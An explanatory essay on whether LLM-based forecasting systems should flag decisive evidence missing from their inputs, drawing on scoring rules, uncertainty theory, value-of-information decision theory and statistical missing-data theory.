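# Should AI forecasters say when decisive evidence lies outside their inputs?

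## What it means for evidence to lie outside a forecast

An AI forecaster assigns a probability to an event whose outcome is not yet public. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A user might ask whether a company will file for a stock listing before March, and the system returns a number such as 7% or 50%. That number depends on the system's inputs, which consist of what it learned in training, the prompt, and whatever its searches and tools return. Sometimes the fact that would settle the question already exists outside those inputs, for example in a sealed ruling or an unpublished trial. Whether a forecaster can recognise such cases, and whether it should mention them alongside its number, is an open problem.

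### From question to probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), fits nearly all of these systems into one scheme. A forecaster starts at time t with a query, which fixes the event, the date and the rule for deciding the outcome, and with an information set I, the evidence available before t. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a call to a calculator, adds the result to its working notes and picks again. When it stops, a final step turns the notes into P(Z = 1 | I), the probability that the event happens (Z = 1) rather than not (Z = 0), given I. Every forecast is therefore a probability given some body of evidence, but the user usually sees only the probability.

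In the simplest systems, the loop is a single step. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, has published the prompt for its own entries. The model receives the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and today's date. It must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario ending in No and one ending in Yes, then finish with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%". The prompt includes no instruction to consider what the news summary might lack.

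Other systems do far more work to produce the same kind of output. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several agents search and reason independently, a supervisor runs further searches to reconcile their answers, and a statistical correction then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a commercial forecaster estimated the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%, with several paragraphs of reasons. A rationale of that length could mention missing evidence, but a user who copies only the 7% into a spreadsheet would lose that information.

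### A coin and a sealed letter

Question A is whether a fair coin will land heads when someone tosses it tomorrow. Question B is whether a regulator will announce tomorrow that it has approved a certain drug. The regulator has already decided and put its decision in a sealed letter. Public evidence on the drug is evenly balanced, so an outsider gives 50% to both questions. Someone who had read the letter would give 95% or 5% to Question B, depending on the decision, allowing a 5% chance that a late reversal or clerical error changes the announcement. The outsider's 50% is consistent with these two forecasts because it is their average.

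A company that must decide today whether to build a factory for the drug has good reason to find out what the letter contains, or to worry that a trading partner has seen it. No enquiry would help anyone predict the coin toss. The letter is decisive evidence, meaning evidence that would move the forecast far enough to change what a user should do. A missing-evidence flag is a statement, attached to a forecast, that decisive evidence probably exists, or soon will, outside the inputs. A forecast for Question B, about the drug, should carry this flag, but one for Question A, about the coin, should not.

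The usual measures of forecasting skill do not capture this difference. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster says 70% on ten occasions, the event should happen on seven of them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

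The Brier score, where lower is better, is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it believes. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% or 50% instead raises the expected score to 0.25. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would do better by exaggerating, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Under a proper rule, then, the outsider should answer 50% to Question B, and mentioning the letter does not improve the score.

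Suppose the outsider gives a 50% forecast for each of 200 such coins and 200 such letters. About 100 coins land heads and about 100 drugs win approval, so the forecasts are calibrated for both sets, and the Brier score is 0.25 for both. Someone who had read all the letters would say 95% for half of the drugs and 5% for the rest, and would be right about 95% of the time. That person would also be calibrated, but with a Brier score of about 0.0475.

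Foster and Hart (2022) give a starker example in *Calibeating*, where rainy and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart split the score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is the variance of outcomes among cases that received the same forecast. The reader of the letters gains entirely on refinement, by distinguishing cases that the outsider cannot tell apart. With independent fair coins, no one can distinguish the cases in advance, so the refinement part stays close to 0.25 whatever anyone forecasts.

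Calibration is a weak requirement. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a prediction is calibrated if and only if it is the correct conditional expectation for some information set, which can be rich or nearly empty. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) treats calibration as relative to a chosen information set, since a forecaster may not have access to the full one. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that enlarging the information set improves the score of an ideal forecast unless the smaller set already gives the same forecast. The coin in Question A falls under this exception, because adding everything that anyone knows today leaves the forecast at 50%. In Question B, adding the letter moves the forecast by 45 points.

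So the outsider cannot use its own record to distinguish the two sets of questions. A comparison with a better-informed forecaster, or some knowledge of how the events come about, could distinguish them. For example, an outsider who knows that this regulator decides before it announces can infer that a letter exists without knowing what is in it. Any useful flag has to rest on this kind of inference.

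### Four reasons for an uncertain forecast

A forecast might sit near 50% for several reasons, including chance and hidden evidence. Noguer i Alonso (2026) argues in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* that hidden evidence is normal in financial markets. On this account, price movements always have causes, but these are often concealed or expensive to observe, so a trader with a private signal may be able to predict a move that a trader with only public information cannot. Some evidence is also more deeply hidden than other evidence. A document that a better search query would have found is, strictly speaking, outside the inputs, but another search can retrieve it, while no search can reveal the contents of a sealed letter.

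If the regulator's committee instead does not vote until Thursday, a week before the announcement, the decisive evidence does not exist yet. Even a leak could not supply it today, but a user who can wait until Friday might learn a great deal before the announcement. This case somewhat resembles chance, because the coin will also produce evidence eventually. But the coin's evidence is the outcome itself, while the committee's vote comes before the event being forecast and leaves time to act on it.

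The fourth reason is poor use of evidence the forecaster already has. Suppose the search results had included the regulator's record of refusing nine in ten comparable applications, and the system still answered 50%. Xu and colleagues note that agents can reach conclusions that their own earlier steps do not support, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because the outcome is not yet known. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the way typical search agents weigh what they find in a running narrative and then assign a probability without explicitly deriving it from the evidence. A missing-evidence flag would do harm in such a case, because it would send the user to look for evidence the system had already read.

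Most real questions mix these reasons, and even Question B does to some extent. A yes-or-no event at 50% has a variance of 0.25. Reading the letter would remove 0.2025 of that, leaving 0.0475 for reversals and errors. For the coin, none of the variance can be removed. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much learning a fact is expected to improve a forecast or a decision.

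### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself and supposedly can't be reduced by more knowledge, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be. The coin seems to be a case of the first and the letter a case of the second. But in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin in a toss could predict the result better than chance. If that state is included among the inputs, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty experiments can reduce, so whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available.

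The letter is also hard to classify. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Past rulings are samples, but the letter is a feature of one case, so on this usage uncertainty about it is aleatoric, like uncertainty about the coin. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two, that the event is certain or that it is impossible, which is nearly the outsider's position with the letter. One school of thought measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree and puts this learner's at the maximum, while another counts how many possibilities remain and puts it close to the minimum. Kirchhof and colleagues add that when a system can search or ask questions, which uncertainties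 count as reducible becomes partly subjective.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a cleaner answer, using an example almost identical to the letter. A hidden value J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ordinary data all come from one place, where the observations are coin flips unrelated to J. The question concerns another place, where the observation equals J. A learner's uncertainty stays at one bit however much ordinary data it collects, but a single observation from the other place removes it. Young distinguishes three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source reduces. In a noisier version, the observation matches J only most of the time. If it matches 95% of the time, Young's formula splits the one bit into about 0.71 that the letter would remove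 and 0.29 that would remain.

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how far their answers differ. Young also proves that under one kind of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty about J stays the same, because all the models have correctly learned to predict 50%. The proof does not cover a search agent run ten times, but if something similar holds there, ten runs that all give 50% for the letter would look just like ten runs that all give 50% for the coin.

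Calling uncertainty "epistemic" doesn't help a user much unless the forecaster also says what evidence is missing and who has it, as in "The regulator has probably decided, and the decision is not public."

### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

When AI forecasts were clearly worse than good human ones, poor use of evidence was an obvious possible explanation for much of their error. That gap has mostly closed. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. They projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

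Parity may have come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and relies on extrapolation to cover the time since; it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the 2024 baseline comes from individuals working largely alone, and that teams do better. It also questions whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. That suspicion has some basis, since Bastani and colleagues had found that one model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

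Metaculus tournaments avoid the stale baseline because professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But de Neufville (2026), who was working with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led a separate contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, on August 20. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional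 questions, but lists conditional questions and AI progress among the areas where its skill is weaker or unproven.

Some people expect both groups to stall at about this level. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who hold that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to it. They attribute that error to randomness in the events. Some of it may be random, but bots and professionals in these tournaments work mostly from public evidence, and neither group can read the letters. Some of the error that outsiders cannot reduce may therefore come from missing evidence, and we cannot tell from a table of average scores how much is due to chance.

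## Decision theory: what a probability alone leaves out

If the stakes are the same, someone who must bet immediately should treat a 50% forecast for the drug like a 50% forecast for the coin, but someone who can look for evidence first should treat them differently. Philosophers and economists have studied this difference for about a century, mostly by asking how much a piece of evidence is worth before anyone has seen it.

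### What the letter is worth

One measure of the value of information is the expected fall in entropy. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. It is 1 bit at 50%, the maximum, and zero at 0% or 100%. A reader of the letter ends up at 95% or 5%, where the entropy is 0.286 bits, so the letter is worth 0.714 bits. The expected Brier score, as before, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, while neither measure changes for the coin.

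Another measure is how much the evidence raises the expected payoff of a decision. Suppose a company can either decline a bet or take it, winning 100 if the regulator announces approval and losing 100 if it does not. Without the letter, the bet has an expected payoff of zero, the same as declining. With the letter, the company bets only if the letter reads "approved", which happens half the time, and its expected payoff is then 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. Otherwise it declines and gets nothing, so the average is 45, and the company should pay up to that much to read the letter first. By the same measure, any evidence available now about the coin is worth nothing.

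In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow work through a bet of the same form on a racehorse, where the evidence is a tip. Even an unreliable tip can be worth having. At stakes of 100, a tip that could move the chance of winning only to 55% or 45% would be worth 5.

The number of bits of uncertainty a document removes doesn't determine how much money it is worth. If the company stood to lose 5,000 instead of 100, it would need a probability above 98% to accept the bet. The letter never raises the probability above 95%, so the company would decline whatever the letter contains. The letter would therefore be worth nothing to the company, although it would still remove 0.714 bits. A document that moves a forecast from 50% to either 52% or 48% removes only about 0.001 bits, but it is worth 20,000 for a bet that wins or loses a million.

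In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. The Brier score fits this definition, because a forecaster fined its Brier score would save 0.2025 on average by reading the letter. Entropy corresponds to a different schedule of fines. A figure in bits is therefore the value of the letter for one particular decision, which may not be the one the user faces.

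Entropy is a better justified measure of information's value for investors. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) consider investors who fear ruin and can buy information before choosing among investments. They rank source A above source B if any such investor who would refuse A at some price would also refuse B at that price. For a given starting belief, ranking sources by how much they reduce entropy gives exactly this order, whatever the investor's wealth or tastes. But they show that no ranking of this kind holds for all starting beliefs, and a user with a single decision to make does not need a general ranking.

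### Good's theorem

The letter could not have had negative value for the company, which could have ignored it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this. If evidence is free, a rational person's expected utility from looking at it before choosing is at least as high as from choosing straight away.

Others had reached similar results earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson. In Hosiasson's example, someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on the back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Both figures are correct for the evidence behind them, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer the better-informed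 one. Hosiasson and Good answered that people who act on it can expect to do better.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the core of the proof. Choosing now yields the highest of the options' average payoffs, while choosing after seeing the evidence yields the average of the best payoffs available under each possible result, which is never smaller. In the company's case, the bet is worth 90 if the letter reads "approved" and −90 if it reads "refused", and declining is worth 0 either way. Both options average 0, so the best choice now is worth 0. If the company chooses after reading the letter, it gets 90 or 0, which average 45. Waiting adds nothing only when one option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be, as with the bet that could lose 5,000.

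The proof needs several conditions. As Ahmed and Salow explain, "free" means that looking takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity. Looking must not change the events that the decision depends on, so the theorem would not cover a company whose enquiries annoyed the regulator into refusing. The person must update by the rules of probability and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. The possible observations must be mutually exclusive and cover every case.

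Each condition can fail. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first learn who the villain is. The information is free and relevant, but it spoils the novel, so the reader is better off without it. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring values, with the true one in the middle. The person can bet on odd or even positions, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so declining both is best. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" looks 67% likely and the person buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position. The example depends on the person not knowing exactly which evidence the glance gave them, and some philosophers reject that description.

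Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad*, show that the theorem also fails for people with imprecise beliefs, such as "somewhere between 30% and 60%", under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. But *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to one way of learning from uncertain evidence, which might cover a rumour about the letter's contents.

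These exceptions matter little for the letter, which reads either "approved" or "refused", and reading it does not affect the drug's prospects. For most users of forecasts, the important limit is that Good's theorem assumes evidence is free, which it rarely is. A forecaster that mentions missing evidence invites its user to spend time or money getting it, and the theorem does not settle whether that is worthwhile.

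### Weight and resilience

Ramsey called his note "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge". The term "weight" came from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can move the probability up, down or not at all, but it always adds weight. Torsell recounts that Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one based on more evidence, and found the question "highly perplexing".

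Keynes illustrated weight with two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the case of the first urn.

Weight is close to what a missing-evidence flag should report, but it measures the evidence a forecaster has rather than the evidence it lacks. If the public file on the drug held thousands of pages of evenly balanced trial data, the 50% forecast would have a great deal of weight behind it, and the letter would still move it by 45 points.

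Resilience comes closer. A credence, or degree of belief, is resilient if its holder expects new evidence to move it very little. If someone draws a white ball from each of Keynes's urns and puts it back, the chance that the next ball is white stays at 50% for the urn with equal numbers. For the other urn, it rises to 67% if every proportion was equally likely to begin with.

A forecaster can expect its forecast to change without expecting it to rise on average. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that a rational credence today must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later, as the outsider's 50% does. If a forecaster thought the letter was more likely to contain good news, it should already have given a higher number. That leaves the spread of possible future forecasts for the forecaster to report in a flag.

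Lewis adds that the spread can be lopsided, so the most likely movement is predictable even though the average movement is zero. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening by a deadline, including a 1% chance of happening tomorrow. If it doesn't happen tomorrow, the forecast falls to about 9.1%. The forecast therefore has a 99% chance of falling slightly and a 1% chance of jumping to 100%, and the average is still 10%.

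How far a forecast is expected to move also determines how much the evidence should improve it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that for a rational updater, the expected movement of belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The letter moves the forecast up or down by 0.45, and the square of that, 0.2025, is the improvement in the expected Brier score. A forecaster that can estimate its own movement can therefore estimate how much the evidence would improve its expected Brier score without knowing what the evidence contains.

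Gregory Lewis has also proposed a way of stating resilience in words. People who are unsure of a number often make it vaguer, writing "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" when their best guess is 12%. Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth into any calculation that uses it, and the reader still doesn't learn how unsure the forecaster was. Lewis would have the forecaster keep the 12% and add that they expect another five hours of work to move it by about six points. Another version gives a range for what a panel of superforecasters would answer. A forecaster can later check such statements by doing the extra work and seeing how far the number moves.

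This format is better than a vague range, but a forecaster who used it carelessly would overlook the letter. Another five hours with the public documents would barely move the outsider's forecast, and another five hours of study would barely move the forecast for the coin. If resilience means resistance to further effort, the two forecasts are equally resilient. To show the difference, the forecaster has to name the evidence: "I put this at 50%. More searching would probably not change that, but the regulator may already have decided, and its decision would move the forecast to about 95% or 5%."

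A low-resilience forecast does not always justify an enquiry, either. The reference entry *Value of information* notes that information is usually more valuable when credences are less resilient, because new evidence is then more likely to change them. The company facing a loss of 5,000 is an exception, since it has no reason to read the letter even though the letter would change its forecast by 45 points.

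### The limits of a given set of inputs

Statisticians have a related way of asking how good a forecast could be. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, defines forecastability as the mutual information between the outcome and a declared set of inputs. Mutual information is the entropy of the outcome without the inputs minus its average entropy with them:

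I(Y; inputs) = H(Y) − H(Y | inputs)

Here Y is the outcome and H is entropy. The formula gives an exact limit under log loss, which penalises a forecaster by log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what happened. The baseline forecaster ignores the inputs and always states the event's overall frequency. On average, no method can beat it by more than the forecastability. Catt credits this result to Timothy DelSole's earlier work on climate prediction.

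If regulators approve half of all drugs and the public evidence on this type of drug is always evenly balanced, the public inputs have a forecastability of zero. Even a perfect forecaster with only those inputs would answer 50% and incur an average penalty of 1 bit. Adding the letter to the inputs raises forecastability to 0.714 bits.

Catt splits the expected penalty into a part fixed by the inputs and a part due to imperfect use of them. A better method can shrink only the second. Condensing the inputs can never raise forecastability, so a summary of the news contains at most as much information about the outcome as the news itself. Running a model for longer on the same documents cannot reduce the first part, though a new model trained on more text might, because training knowledge counts among the inputs.

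Forecastability can be low because the inputs omit useful evidence, even when the event is not random. One of Catt's examples is a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, where the forecaster sees only the latest value. That value supplies about 0.0006 bits of information (converted from Catt's units) about the value six months ahead, but 0.7 bits about the value twelve months ahead. A forecaster predicting six months ahead would therefore do better to look up the figure from six months ago. That figure is outside the declared inputs, but it comes a full year before the target and so supplies 0.7 bits about it.

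Whether to raise a flag should depend on how much information some further evidence J would add about the outcome Y, written I(Y; J | inputs). This is 0.714 bits for the letter and zero for the coin, whatever evidence available today is used as J. Forecastability from the current inputs doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is zero in both. The remaining entropy limits how much further evidence could add, but that limit is 1 bit in both cases.

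Forecastability can also be hard to estimate in practice. Catt suggests using at least 200 past observations and no more than three recent values of the series, but a language model answering a one-off question about a regulator has no comparable data. It may have information about other regulators and drugs from which it can estimate how often a decision precedes its announcement, but that estimate is itself a forecast and can be wrong.

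### Is the probability enough?

A calibrated probability is all a user needs for a decision if they must act now and can learn nothing more. The company's expected payoff from the bet is 200p − 100, where p is the probability of approval. It should therefore bet if p is above 50% and decline if p is below, whether the uncertainty comes from a coin or a letter.

If the company can also wait, ask or pay, the value of that option depends on more than p. The table shows the letter's value at several starting forecasts, assuming the letter would still move the forecast to either 95% or 5%.

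| Forecast without the letter | Expected payoff without the letter | Expected payoff with the letter | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 (decline) | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 (decline) | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 0 (either) | 45 | 45 |
| 80% | 60 (bet) | 75 | 15 |
| 93% | 86 (bet) | 88 | 2 |

If a delay costs 10, the company should wait for the letter when the forecast is 20%, 50% or 80%, and act at once when it is 7% or 93%. If the event were instead the toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the company should never wait. The flag therefore matters even when the forecast is a fairly confident 80%, because the company should bet on the coin now but hold off on the drug, although the two forecasts are identical and both may be perfectly calibrated.

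A user who has to act immediately can also make a bad decision by relying on the probability alone if someone else has seen the evidence. Suppose a trading partner has read the letter and offers to take the other side of the bet, which the partner will do only if the letter reads "refused". Given the offer, the chance of approval is 5%, and the company should expect to lose 90 by accepting. The forecast of 50% was right for its inputs, but the offer is new evidence. A company that does not know a decision may already exist has little reason to treat the offer as evidence.

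The company could calculate everything in the table if it had more probabilities, such as the chance that the regulator has already decided and the forecast given each possible decision. The economist could reply that the user should therefore ask for them. This is sound, but the economist would be conceding that a single probability is not enough when more evidence is obtainable. A good flag would summarise the additional probabilities.

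### If something is always missing

A different objection is that a flag would be useless because it would be true of every forecast. Some unseen fact could change almost any probability. For instance, a committee member's diary might reveal doubts about the drug. Users could not act on a warning that "decisive evidence may exist elsewhere" if the forecaster attached it to every answer.

The objection is right about flags without a threshold. A companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026), sets a threshold for building a forecasting model, which is the smallest improvement in expected log loss that would justify the effort. It depends on the model's cost and the stakes of the decision. Catt applies it to the inputs a forecaster already has, but a similar threshold can determine when to flag evidence the forecaster lacks.

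Suppose a user asks 100 questions at 50%, each with the win-or-lose-100 bet attached, and ten of them involve a letter. An enquiry costs 10 and always finds the letter if there is one, and finding a letter is worth 45. If the forecaster flags every question and the user follows up every flag, the enquiries cost 1,000 and the letters bring in 450, so the user would do better to ignore the flags. Now suppose the forecaster flags eight of the ten letters and nine of the other 90 questions. The 17 enquiries cost 170 and bring in 360, a profit of 190. The flags need not be very accurate, since following them up is profitable as long as more than about 22% (10/45) are correct.

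That percentage depends heavily on whether the user can get the evidence. If an enquiry has only a one-in-five chance of obtaining the letter, a correct flag brings in 9 on average, which no longer covers the enquiry's cost of 10. The flag might still be useful as a warning against betting with someone better informed, or as a reason to wait if delay would do little harm.

Often a forecaster has no information about its user's stakes, so it needs a threshold on expected movement instead. It could raise a flag only if identifiable evidence would probably move the forecast by at least ten points. The letter would easily meet that threshold, but the committee member's diary probably wouldn't. A fixed number of points works badly for rare events, though. If the chance of a serious accident is 2%, evidence that settled the matter would move the forecast by only about four points on average, since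 it would nearly always lower 2% to zero. Under the ten-point rule, a forecaster would never flag such evidence, even if it were an inspector's report that could prevent the accident.

One remedy is to measure the share of the forecast's variance that the evidence would remove. For the letter this is 0.2025 out of 0.25, or 81%, and evidence that settled the accident question would remove all of the variance. The threshold might be 20%, say, for a flag that takes little of the user's time, and higher for one that means stopping to investigate. When the forecaster does know the stakes, it should use them, because a small change in the probability can matter a great deal when the losses are large.

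These thresholds also have to account for doubt about whether the evidence exists. If the forecaster is 80% sure that the committee has already voted, the expected reduction in variance falls from 0.2025 to 0.162, or 65% of the total. If it is only 10% sure, the expected reduction is 8% of the total, too small to justify a flag under a 20% threshold, even though the letter, if it exists, would be just as decisive.

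## Missing-data theory: what can be inferred about evidence that was not seen

A forecaster that has not seen the committee's decision must use what it knows about how such decisions reach the public to judge how likely it is that the committee has already voted. Statisticians have worked on a version of this problem for decades, mostly for surveys with unanswered questions and medical studies whose patients drop out.

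### Three ways for data to go missing

Suppose companies have finished 100 trials of drugs like the one in Question B, and a forecaster wants to know what share succeeded. The companies have published 60 of the results, of which 42 (70%) were successes. Whether 70% is a good estimate for all 100 trials depends on why the other 40 results are missing.

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians still use the three cases that came out of that work. In one, data are missing completely at random, which means the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the data. If a server fault had wiped 40 result files at random, the remaining 60 would be a fair sample and 70% would be a sensible estimate.

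Data are missing at random if the chance that a result is missing depends only on things the analyst can see. Suppose large companies ran 50 of the trials and published 40 results, with 32 successes, while small companies ran the other 50 and published 20, with 10 successes. If small companies published less only because they are slower with paperwork, and neither group's publishing depended on the results, then about 80% of all the large companies' trials succeeded and about 50% of the small companies' trials did, which averages to 65%. The raw success rate of 70% is too high because large companies are overrepresented among the published trials, but the forecaster knows each company's size and can correct for it.

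Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. If companies publish every success and leave most of their failures unpublished, all 40 unpublished trials failed, and the true success rate is 42%.

These categories describe how a gap can bias an estimate, not how much the missing fact matters. The regulator seals its letter until the announcement whether the answer is "approved" or "refused", so the lack of news favours neither. The outsider's 50% is therefore unbiased, even though the letter is decisive evidence. When companies hide failures, a forecaster that ignores the gap not only lacks the decisive evidence but also gives a biased estimate.

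### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The success rate is 65% under the slow-paperwork account and 42% under the buried-failures account. Both accounts predict exactly the same published results, so even ten thousand more trials with the same pattern would not favor either one. If the slow-paperwork account is right, large companies had 40 successes and 10 failures and published 80% of each, which gives 32 and 8. If the buried-failures account is right, they had 32 successes and 18 failures and published all of the successes but only 8 of the failures. The small companies' figures match in the same way.

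Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that any model in which the gaps depend on the unseen values has a counterpart that treats the gaps as random and fits the observed data exactly as well. To build the counterpart, an analyst fits the original model to the data, keeps everything it implies about the observed values, and replaces its predictions for each missing value with the ones that hold across all cases sharing the same observed values. The two models usually give different answers for the missing values, and an analyst can test one against the other only by first assuming that the true model belongs to some narrow family.

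Their example is a forecast of Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. A month before the vote, a survey asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Not voting counted as a No. Many people answered "don't know" to at least one question. Among those who answered both, 92.9% were Yes voters, which is higher than the figure for the whole sample could be, however the missing answers were filled in. Two analyses that treated the missing answers as random estimated 89.2% and 88.3%. A third, which did not, estimated 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%.

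Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that treating gaps as random is a sensible main approach. It worked well there, but the analysts could check only after the vote. The result may not carry over to companies with failed drugs, which have a stronger motive to stay silent than undecided voters do. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

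Researchers disagree somewhat about how untestable the assumption is. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that data can refute a stricter version of it, which applies to whole variables instead of individual cases, but can never verify that version. Collecting some of the missing values is more useful. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), on gaps in health records, notes that the assumption becomes testable in principle once researchers have followed up some of the missing cases. A forecaster could do something similar with old cases. If a later law forced companies to disclose overdue results, and a quarter of those turned out to be successes, the forecaster might expect 10 successes among its 40 missing trials, for an overall success rate of 52%.

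That estimate depends on information outside the 60 published results: who has to report, how soon they usually do, and what they gain by withholding results. If the trials ended last week, the missing results probably reflect ordinary delay. If they ended three years ago and the companies are publicly traded, so that good news would raise their share price, most of the missing results are probably bad.

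### What silence is worth

The same knowledge lets a forecaster learn from finding nothing. Suppose the question is whether a company is secretly planning to sell a division, 20 in every 100 comparable companies have such a plan, and newspapers never print a false report. If newspapers report 90% of real plans, they expose 18 companies and miss two. That leaves 82 companies without coverage, two of which have a plan, so finding no report lowers the probability from 20% to 2.4%. If newspapers report only 10% of real plans, 18 of the 98 companies without coverage have one, and finding no report lowers the probability only to 18.4%.

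When false reports never occur, silence multiplies the odds of a plan by 1 − r, where r is the chance that a real plan would have produced a report. Odds of 1 to 4 become 0.1 to 4 when r is 0.9, and 0.9 to 4 when r is 0.1. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore not strictly true. The blog post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* describes it as the limiting case as r approaches zero. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise argue that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak inductive arguments, but that other arguments of the same form are good.

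So the forecaster needs a model of the reporting process as well as a model of the event. Search tools make this harder because a search can miss a report that exists. Suppose newspapers report 90% of plans, the search engine indexes 70% of those reports, and the query finds 80% of the indexed ones. The chance of finding a report of a real plan is then about 50%, and an empty search lowers the probability of a plan to about 11%. A forecaster that treated the empty search as proof that no newspaper had reported a plan would answer 2.4%. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests this kind of judgement in language models, which must decide whether an absence justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown.

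A flag is also more useful when reporting is poor. Learning the truth about the company's plan would move the 2.4% forecast by about five points on average, and the 18.4% forecast by about 30. Both forecasts follow a search that found nothing, but only the 18.4% forecast gives most users much reason to keep asking.

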